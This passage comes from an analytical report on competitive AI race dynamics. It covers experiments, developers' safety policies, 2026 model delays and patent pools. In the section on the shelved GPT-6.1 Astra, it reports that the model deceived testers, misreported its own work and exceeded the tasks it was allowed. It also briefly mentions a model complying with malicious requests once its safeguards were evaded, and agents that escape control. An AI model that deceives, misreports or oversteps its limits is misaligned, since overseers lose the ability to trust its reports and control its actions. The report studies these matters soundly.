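A player who chose Unsafe and won or tied may suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20% chance of losing everything.

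A lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds can beat a rival who always chooses Safe, at a risk of less than 7%. If both players always choose Safe, each can expect 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. The incentive to be unsafe can therefore leave both players worse off at the two higher levels of risk, but at the lowest level both do slightly better by being unsafe.

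### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, filing them publicly before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict how that person would race. The data supported neither hypothesis.

From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. The experiment was too small to detect a very slight difference, but it would probably have detected a large one.

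Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70, as a measure of their attitude to risk. People who chose riskier gambles were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe in the race, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Participants in it chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than in the other two versions in a simple comparison, although one caption in the paper reverses the direction. The difference is not significant in the regressions, which control for age, sex and nationality. The three versions also ran at different times and drew different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the gap may have little to do with risk.

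### Matching a rival's risk

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how each choice depended on what had already happened in the race. This analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. It is exploratory, so its findings are more likely to be due to chance than preregistered ones.

Most clearly, people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. In a simple regression, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.0; coefficient 0.863, standard error 0.123). A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would have a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

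The effect is smaller in other versions of the analysis. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (standard error 0.192) for participants who had themselves just chosen Safe. It falls to 0.282 (standard error 0.148), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, in the preregistered type of model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout.

The last figure may be too low. The players were strangers, so if both members of a pair were unusually reckless, one had probably influenced the other in earlier rounds. A model that treats this recklessness as a fixed trait of the pair removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. But every choice depends on the whole history of the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these coefficients isolates the effect of one move on the next.

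### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The table shows how a one-step lead changes the log-odds of choosing Unsafe. A negative number means people who are behind take more risks.

| Regression | Effect of a one-step lead | Standard error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.106 | 0.057 | No |
| Simple, with first-round choice | +0.065 | 0.067 | No |
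| With interactions | −0.238 | 0.150 | No |
| With interactions and first-round choice | −0.296 | 0.149 | Yes |
| Preregistered type | −0.286 | 0.155 | No |

Only one of the five estimates is significant, and the two simple regressions give the opposite sign. The last three estimates also apply only when both players have just chosen Safe, which happened in a minority of rounds. For other situations, adding up the coefficients of the fourth regression gives an effect of −0.078 if only the rival has just chosen Unsafe, +0.170 if only the participant has, and +0.205 if both have. So after both players chose Unsafe, the player in front was if anything slightly more likely to choose it again.

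Even where trailing players chose Unsafe more often, fear of falling behind is only one possible reason. A player who loses the race keeps all the round payments and cannot suffer a setback. Unsafe pays more in every round, so a player who expects to lose has nothing to gain from choosing Safe. A real developer that is behind is not protected in this way, because a dangerous model can do damage whether or not its developer is leading.

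Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which simulated players always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy their rival's last move. When success strongly affects which strategies spread, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90%, whereas real participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. The model comes close to the data only when its players choose largely at random. It reasonably describes how copying could sustain risky play, but the researchers picked its strategies after seeing the results, so the fit is not independent support for that explanation.

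### What happens in laboratory patent races

Older experiments have no safety choice. Participants decide how much to spend on research, and the first to reach a target wins a prize.

Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model and found that, contrary to its prediction, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. A widening gap did not push the race towards monopoly either. Tied players did invest more near the finish, as predicted, but players in general invested more as they progressed, which the theory does not explain.

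Later experiments fit the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 participants run 470 races based on a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' model. Players needed 16 points of knowledge to win a prize of 20 units, worth five Canadian dollars. In each round they could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players bought at least one point, each received an extra point to represent learning from the other's research.

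As in the original model, level rivals should sprint, here by buying two points, and a follower at least two points behind should quit. The participants' average purchases followed the predicted order:

| Position at the start of a round | Longer races | Shorter races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But followers gave up much less readily than the theory predicts, even after allowing for those only one point behind. Leaders in turn kept spending more than they would have needed to against a rival who had quit.

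Kassab and Xie's races may suit the theory better than Zizzo's because research always succeeds in them, so a follower can catch up only by outspending the leader. In Zizzo's experiment, progress was uncertain, and a follower could hope to catch up by luck.

*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) also found that close rivals spent the most, in experiments where the race continued after each prize. In most versions, one player eventually took a lasting lead. The researchers could explain the high spending in close races by assuming that people usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes. They found that a desire to beat the other person had little to do with it.

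In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) varied how much rivals earned when they were level. A player one step ahead received 200 points a period and the player behind received nothing. Level players either split the 200 points or, under full competition, got nothing. Full competition led level players to spend more on research. The probability of success they chose rose by about 10 percentage points when the game was likely to last and by about 6 when it was likely to end soon. Players who were behind spent less under full competition, because catching up would earn them less.

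This result matters for AI because it separates two things people often mean by competition. Fierce price competition between equally good models would give each developer a stronger reason to pull ahead, but it could discourage a developer that is further behind.

### Why followers spend less but may risk more

In these patent races, players who are behind mostly cut back on research, while Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players who are behind in an AI race game take more risks. The results are compatible because trying to catch up has different financial consequences in the two games. A follower in a patent race has to pay for extra research and loses that money if the leader still wins. In the AI race game, the faster option also pays more in every round.

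AI development resembles both kinds of experiment. Training a stronger model is expensive, so a developer that is far behind may drop out, as in the patent races. Skipping a month of tests is more like choosing Unsafe, because it saves both money and time. A struggling developer might therefore spend less on research and take less care, but none of these experiments let players make both choices.

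Berger and Pope reported in 2011 that basketball teams were more likely to win when slightly behind, which suggested that being in that position motivates people. *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* looked for the same effect in Australian football, American football and rugby and found none. In basketball, it found the effect only in men's professional matches from the period that Berger and Pope had studied. The AI race experiment's finding about people who are behind is a single exploratory result, so it needs similar checks.

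Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, tested when rivals work together by letting players choose between joint and independent research. In theory, cooperation never happens once the leader is more than one step ahead, and partners move slowly. The results from a sample of 86 races broadly matched these predictions, though less clearly. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, players who started level were more likely to cooperate but tended to break up as they neared the finish. If the same were true of AI, an agreement to slow down would be easiest to reach between equals and hardest to keep when a decisive advance seemed close.

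### What the experiments leave out

The main limitation of the AI race experiment is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so they cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to racing. People playing alone might also have chosen Unsafe often, because it pays more in each round. The paper's advice to reduce competitive pressure may be right, but the experiment did not test it.

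A setback in the game also harms only the player who caused it, while the worry about AI is mostly about harm to other people. Participants might have been more careful if their choices could cost a stranger money, or less careful because they would not have borne the loss themselves.

The players were individuals competing for a few pounds, dollars or Swiss francs. Companies and states might be more cautious than a person doing a 20-minute task, because a company has directors, lawyers and a reputation, and a state has ministries that disagree with each other. But large stakes can also make the prize harder to resist, so it is unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate the risks that companies and states would take.

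Even the experiments called patent races involve no actual patents. The winner receives a sum of money, and nobody has to disclose an invention, draft a claim or sue a rival. These experiments are evidence about how people behave in contests for an exclusive prize, so they apply to patenting only to the extent that patents provide such a prize.

### What a misleading ranking could do

In the AI race experiment, participants saw exactly how many steps each player had taken. Governments cannot see each other's progress in AI this precisely, and patent counts are one of the substitutes. The United States is far behind China in patents, although it leads in models and computing power. If perceived position affects how much risk a state accepts, an American government that relied on patent counts could cut safety work to catch up with China when it is already ahead in the technology it cares about.

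No experiment described here tested this inference. The one significant estimate for race position gives a rough idea of the possible size of the effect. Suppose a player one step ahead has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the player wrongly believed they were one step behind, and reacted to that belief as participants reacted to their real position, the chance would rise to about 64%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 76%. In other situations, the effect could be close to zero or reversed.

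The patent races suggest that the size of the gap a country wrongly perceived would matter too. A country that believed it was hopelessly behind might give up, while one that believed the race was close might spend the most. A country that looked only at a six-to-one deficit in patents could conclude that it had no hope of catching up. If it also considered its lead in models, it could mistake a comfortable position for a close race.

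A patent ranking could also mislead a government about what its rival is doing. The evidence that people respond to a rival's actions is stronger than the evidence that they respond to their position in a race. Japan's patent total, for example, jumped because of SoftBank. A government that saw a similar jump in a rival's total might mistake it for a national effort to speed up AI development, and speed up its own in response.

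Researchers could test this cheaply by running the same AI race but showing half the pairs the true number of steps and the other half a count of fictional patents only loosely related to progress. If players who were actually ahead chose Unsafe more often when the patent count put them behind, the patent ranking would have caused the extra risk. A second version could let players pay to see the true positions, since governments can also consult benchmarks and their own intelligence services.

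## Release decisions and policy arguments under competition

Developers rarely explain why they released a model when they did. But they have published rules for when they would hold one back, and several of those rules now depend on what competitors do. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also made costly delays and explained why. These rules and delays are better evidence about real decisions than an experiment in which people play a game for £2. They support the claim that competition weakens some safety commitments, but are less clear about whether it speeds up releases. None of the reasons the companies gave involves patents.

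### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

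OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, a condition meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

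The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. That holds only if the rival's safeguards almost always fail. Suppose they fail half the time, OpenAI's fail one time in ten, and an attacker tries both models. If the failures are independent, the attacker gets help in 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% of cases. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they failed 40% of the time, they would still be stronger than the rival's, but the attacker would get help in 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of cases. Requiring OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than a careless competitor's is therefore a weak condition, and most of the protection comes from OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

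Companies may not be able to make that judgement well. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that a company may lack the information to check whether a rival's safeguards are weaker. It finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also take competitors' models into account. GovAI adds that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless model adds to the damage done by the first. OpenAI's clause covers catastrophic risks, not everyday accidents, but GovAI also worries that comparisons with rivals could erode safety standards over time. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

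In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but the company does not appear to have announced any change under the clause. The clause is evidence of what OpenAI was prepared to do, but it is not evidence that a rival's release has weakened a safeguard.

Competitors can affect ordinary release decisions too. When OpenAI's internal safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The company's leadership makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

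OpenAI also wrote in the framework that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper checks. It did not cite competition as a reason for the faster pace. Automated tests may be just as good for some risks, but a company that released less often could spend more time on deeper checks.

### Anthropic's promise to delay

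Anthropic originally made a stronger promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened, so it was changing its policy in anticipation of competitive pressure.

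The new policy still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on where competitors stand:

| Competitors' position | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
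| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's own table, but it follows from the other three. It is the danger described in the race models. The promises in the first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test for that level is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

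In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous, and stronger models were available before longer studies ended. Anthropic also blamed slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness, and it doubted that any company could reach the highest levels of security alone. In the policy itself, however, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

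The same post contains some of the best evidence that the old promise mattered. Anthropic says the promise pushed it to build better filters, put into use in May 2025, against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. If a binding promise produced that work, a looser one could produce less. But the new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months and outside review in some circumstances. It is unknown whether Anthropic's total safety effort fell.

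Developers also loosen rules for reasons that have little to do with rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the threats in question did not justify that protection. A launch deadline may have played a part, but Anthropic did not cite one.

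The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. The institute campaigns on AI risk and grades the industry harshly, giving no developer above a D+ for existential safety. Its finding about the pledges depends less on judgement than its grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

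### A shelved model and a delayed training run

Both companies nevertheless slowed down later in 2026. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model in its Astra line might have Critical cyber capability. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models.

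On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

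The timing makes this a useful case. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* noted that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to start. If a close rival always forced a developer to release, OpenAI would have been under strong pressure to release that week.

But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Caution was also partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. Holding back a model that customers liked but that was dangerous to other people would be stronger evidence of restraint.

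The delay was also fairly short. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The company also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This is evidence that OpenAI felt the pressure and paused anyway. The call for common standards is also self-interested, because standards that bound every developer would reduce OpenAI's disadvantage the next time it paused.

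Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. For its next model, it postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the purpose was better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay.

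Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. On those figures, the delay loses an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if Chinese developers keep working and Anthropic does no useful work in the meantime.

The second condition is doubtful. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay in pretraining one model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so progress does not stop.

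Anthropic has made other concessions that may hurt it more. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it plans to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. Yet even with one training run held back, it is developing its models faster than before. METR, a research group Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR believed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself.

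### Competition, revenue and investors

These cases are better evidence about safety commitments than about release dates. Anthropic stated in its own policy that it had changed a promise because of what competitors might do. Neither company has admitted releasing a model early to beat a rival, though few companies would admit this. According to Gan, Amodei and other industry figures object that a lab that slows down may lose commercial leadership. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fierce competition distorts the costs and benefits of responsible development. This is plausible, but the argument is about incentives and does not measure the effect of competition on any launch.

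Even a company without rivals has a financial reason to release a model quickly. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month and become obsolete on a fixed date, regardless of when it was released. A month's delay would cost the company $100 million even if it had no competitors. If the delay also led customers worth another $100 million to switch permanently to a competitor, only the second loss would be due to competition. An observer could not tell from the company's haste which loss it was trying to avoid. The two losses also call for different remedies, because a rule binding all companies would remove the fear of losing customers to rivals but not the wish to start earning sooner.

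Investors may add pressure, although the market's reaction to Anthropic's delay gives little sign of it. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after it went public. Other news may have moved the price, and one day's rise in a volatile new stock does not show that investors reward caution.

Launch timing probably depends more on domestic rivals than on foreign ones. In the laboratory races, people competed hardest when they were level, and by Amodei's account the companies closest to Anthropic are American. OpenAI had to decide what to do about GPT-6.1 Astra on the day another Californian company launched a model. A Chinese model six months behind gives a company less reason to release this week instead of next month.

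China comes up more in arguments against stopping altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He favours slowing down while keeping export controls on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and thinks the US lead leaves even more room for caution than Amodei believes.

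Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, but concedes that leading also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety, which is a bad trade if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. They disagree more about whether the practices are good enough than about whether rivals copy them.

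Governments can also slow releases. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer. A government that often talks about winning the AI race can still hold back one of its country's leading developers.

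### Releases in China

Chinese developers need official clearance before they offer many AI services to the public. Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, a model should, among other things, refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

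The process adds a step between finishing a model and launching it, one that American developers have mostly not faced. But it mainly examines what a model says, including political content, so a model could pass even if it were quite capable of helping with a cyberattack. The authorities had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so the requirement did not stop companies from launching many products.

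Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. The 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover a company that only puts weights online. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards in these models are weaker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, reported in September 2025 that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. The centre belongs to a rival government, so independent replication would be valuable, but the gap is too large to dismiss as a matter of wording. The test does not identify the cause, and DeepSeek might have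 been racing, had fewer safety staff or worried less about these risks.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and previews of its next flagship, V4, about 15 months later, with smaller updates in between. This schedule does not look like a constant rush. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that trouble with training on Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. A shortage of suitable chips can slow a developer down even if it wants to race. DeepSeek has so few patents that they probably do not affect the speed or openness of these releases.

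### How governments use patent rankings

Chinese officials and state media treat patent rankings as evidence of national strength, and have often cited a figure of about 60% for China's share of the world's AI patents. These statements, like the State Council's patent targets, are about what to fund and patent. They give companies a reason to file patents, but no reason to release a model before testing it.

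In the United States, officials have used China's patent numbers mainly in arguments about patent law. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it, wanted the government to counter the story that China was winning because of the volume of its patents. But the commission also treated intellectual property as a matter of national security and used China's patent numbers to support its call for reform.

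*Ex parte Desjardins*, the 2025 decision that made it easier to patent improvements to AI models, is the closest example of officials loosening a rule with the AI race in mind. The USPTO's appeals panel warned that excluding AI from the patent system would endanger American leadership in the technology. Concern about the race changed patent law here, so the case isn't evidence that patents drive the race. The rule also doesn't affect how carefully anyone tests a model.

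President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 loosened AI policy by requiring officials to review, and where necessary undo, measures taken under the previous president's order on AI safety. The order appeals to American "dominance" in AI but does not mention patents. *Winning the Race*, the administration's AI Action Plan published that July, concentrates on removing regulation, building data centres and controlling chip exports.

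Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often officials cite patents, chips, models and investment. A count across hearings and strategy documents would be better evidence than a few prominent examples, but none of the following examples involves a patent measure. Amodei measures the American lead in months between models and wants stricter chip controls. The Senate hearing in September 2026 was about agents that escape control. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

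### Do patents cause haste?

No company or government is publicly known to have brought forward a release or loosened a safety rule because of patents. This does not prove that patents have no influence. An official who has read that China holds three quarters of the world's AI patents may feel more anxious about regulation without citing the figure, and companies do not publish everything their executives discuss. But if patents were an important cause of haste, the effect should be visible in when companies launch products and which companies rush.

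The schedules give little support to the idea that patent filings drive releases. A company can file without launching anything, so OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and still apply for a patent on any invention in it. OpenAI's last-minute filing for Canvas also suggests that its lawyers were working to the product team's timetable.

Patents do not seem to drive the AI race. Heavy filers such as Samsung and State Grid are not the companies most obviously racing. Anthropic files very few patents, yet it rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026 partly because of what its competitors might do.

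## What patent policy and other rules can do

Patents seem to have little influence on when developers release their models, so changing patent policy is unlikely to slow development. Patent policy can change who may use a method and what outsiders learn about it. Governments that want to influence how fast AI develops, or how much effort goes into safety, need other tools. Most of the tools introduced in 2026 are voluntary, and no binding rule in China, the United States or the European Union yet limits how fast a company may develop stronger models.

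### A shared licence for foundation models

In April 2026, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), whose members license patents on foundation models to one another. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The payments company Block and the design-software company Figma are also members, and eBay and TD Bank Group have observers on the board, according to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* (2026).

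The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, but members cannot transfer it or pass it on, according to the law firm CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. The licence covers foundation models and the software behind them, including training software. It excludes hardware, user interfaces, applications and versions of a model built for a particular field, according to Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026). The licence would therefore cover a patent on a method of training a language model, but not one on Meta's headset. Most of the patents that OpenAI filed itself concern product features, so many of them would probably fall outside the licence even if OpenAI joined.

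The pool probably contains far fewer patents than has been reported. Scherer credits the members with more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, but ip fray describes the 33,000 as all the patents they have acquired or filed since 2019. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk mention more than 20,000. Neither figure is the number of patents that members would license to each other.

Data that Scherer obtained from LexisNexis allow a rough estimate of how many patents would qualify for the licence. About 41.2% of Anthropic's portfolio would probably qualify, making up 0.3% of all qualifying patents. PatentVest found about 17 patent families in Anthropic's name, so about seven would qualify, and the whole pool would contain about 2,300 families.

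IBM would supply 60.2% of the pool and Microsoft 31.7%. Anthropic would gain access to a couple of thousand patents in exchange for sharing about seven of its own. IBM would give up less than these numbers suggest, because it could still enforce its patents against everyone outside the group.

### Fewer lawsuits or faster models?

SAIL presents itself to companies mainly as a way to avoid legal costs. If a patent dispute costs $3 million, the annual fee is worth paying when membership lowers a company's yearly chance of a dispute by more than 0.83 percentage points.

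SAIL also wants to limit lawsuits by companies that buy patents only to enforce them. The threat of a countersuit does not deter these companies, because they sell no products that could infringe a patent. Existing licences generally still apply after a patent is sold, so SAIL's members should stay protected if one of them sells a patent. They can still be sued over patents from outside the group. OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI were not members in April, and SAIL was still looking for members at the end of May, according to *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026).

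The obvious safety worry is that easier patent licensing could speed up AI development. At its launch, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) argued that efficient access to these patents "accelerates AI development". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Scherer he suspected that Anthropic saw patent licensing as one of the things slowing it down. If he is right, SAIL removes an obstacle for all its members, and the terms that CMS describes do not require any safety work in return.

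Patents do not seem to have been much of an obstacle, though. OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek all built leading models without a SAIL licence and with few patents of their own. The licence does not reveal any secret methods either, since anyone can already read a published patent. Saving $3 million on lawyers would pay for more chips, but hardly enough to matter to a developer that spends billions.

The same evidence weakens the case for SAIL. If patents rarely hinder developers, sharing them saves little. SAIL makes more sense as low-cost insurance against lawsuits that may come later, as the number of AI patents grows and some owners go out of business or sell their patents.

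In patent-race models, sharing patents could slow research by reducing the reward for being first, but patents are only a small part of that reward in AI.

All of SAIL's members are North American. Its manager, Linda Biel, told Scherer that SAIL had not ruled out Chinese companies but did not want to admit anyone with a history of ignoring intellectual property rights. Yehua Zhang, a lawyer who practises in China, has called on the Chinese government to set up a domestic pool on the same model.

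Two national patent pools would settle disputes within each country but not across the border. Because a patent applies only in the country that granted it, this would matter most to companies that do business in both countries, such as Microsoft and IBM. A developer that sells only in China faces little risk from an American patent. The split would be more harmful if it kept developers in one country from using a safety method patented in the other.

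### Patents on safety methods

Some developers patent safety engineering. OpenAI has sought patents on a content-moderation model and on a check that blocks an AI agent's dangerous actions. If such a patent covered an important safety method and its owner enforced it, rivals would have to pay to license the method, find an alternative the patent didn't cover, or go without.

The owner of a patent on a safety method would often be better off giving the method away. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that would make customers distrust the whole industry, and the patent owner would lose $10 billion as a result. If the rival used the method and it halved the risk, the owner's expected loss would fall by $100 million a year. Charging a fee that led the rival to do without the method would be a mistake, unless being known as safer than the rival brought the owner more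 than $100 million a year in extra sales.

The car industry offers a precedent for sharing safety patents. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use its patent, so most of the benefit went to people who never bought a Volvo.

AI companies could share safety methods through a licence among members, such as SAIL's, or a pledge, such as OpenAI's. SAIL's licence covers training software, so it would probably cover a method of training a model to behave as its developer intends, but it might not cover a filter built into one product. Only members benefit from it. OpenAI's pledge to use its patents only defensively reaches more companies, but a company sets the conditions of its own pledge, and a court may have to decide whether the pledge binds later buyers of the patents.

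Publishing a method is simpler. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on training AI systems with human preferences. Anyone could use the method without a licence, and it became the basis of a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions.

That example also shows why a free licence for "safety methods" would be hard to draft. Training on human preferences made models better behaved, but also made them much more useful and helped start the commercial boom. If the licence covered methods like this one, companies would have to give away research that improves their products, but a narrower definition of safety would leave such methods out.

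SAIL could still offer everyone, including Chinese developers, a separate free licence for a short list of safety methods. PatentVest found no alignment patents in OpenAI's portfolio, so SAIL's members might give up little by offering it. The licence would achieve little at first, and its main value would be to stop a market in safety patents from developing.

A more ambitious idea is to license an important patent only to developers that meet a safety standard. This would work only if developers needed the patented method and the owner could detect its use. Few AI patents seem to meet either condition.

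### What regulators can learn from filings

A regulator who reads a company's patents can learn what kinds of products it is working on and how some of its safeguards are supposed to work. For example, an evaluator who had read OpenAI's application on agents could ask whether the released product has the safety layer the application describes, and then try to get past that layer.

The application would not be enough to answer either question, because an inventor does not have to build everything a patent describes, and patents rarely include how often a safeguard fails. Patents are more useful for deciding what to ask than for judging whether a model is safe.

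The 18-month delay before a patent application is published is a serious problem too, since OpenAI would release about 28 notable models in that time at its 2025 rate. An American applicant who does not seek a patent abroad can ask the USPTO to keep the application unpublished until it grants the patent.

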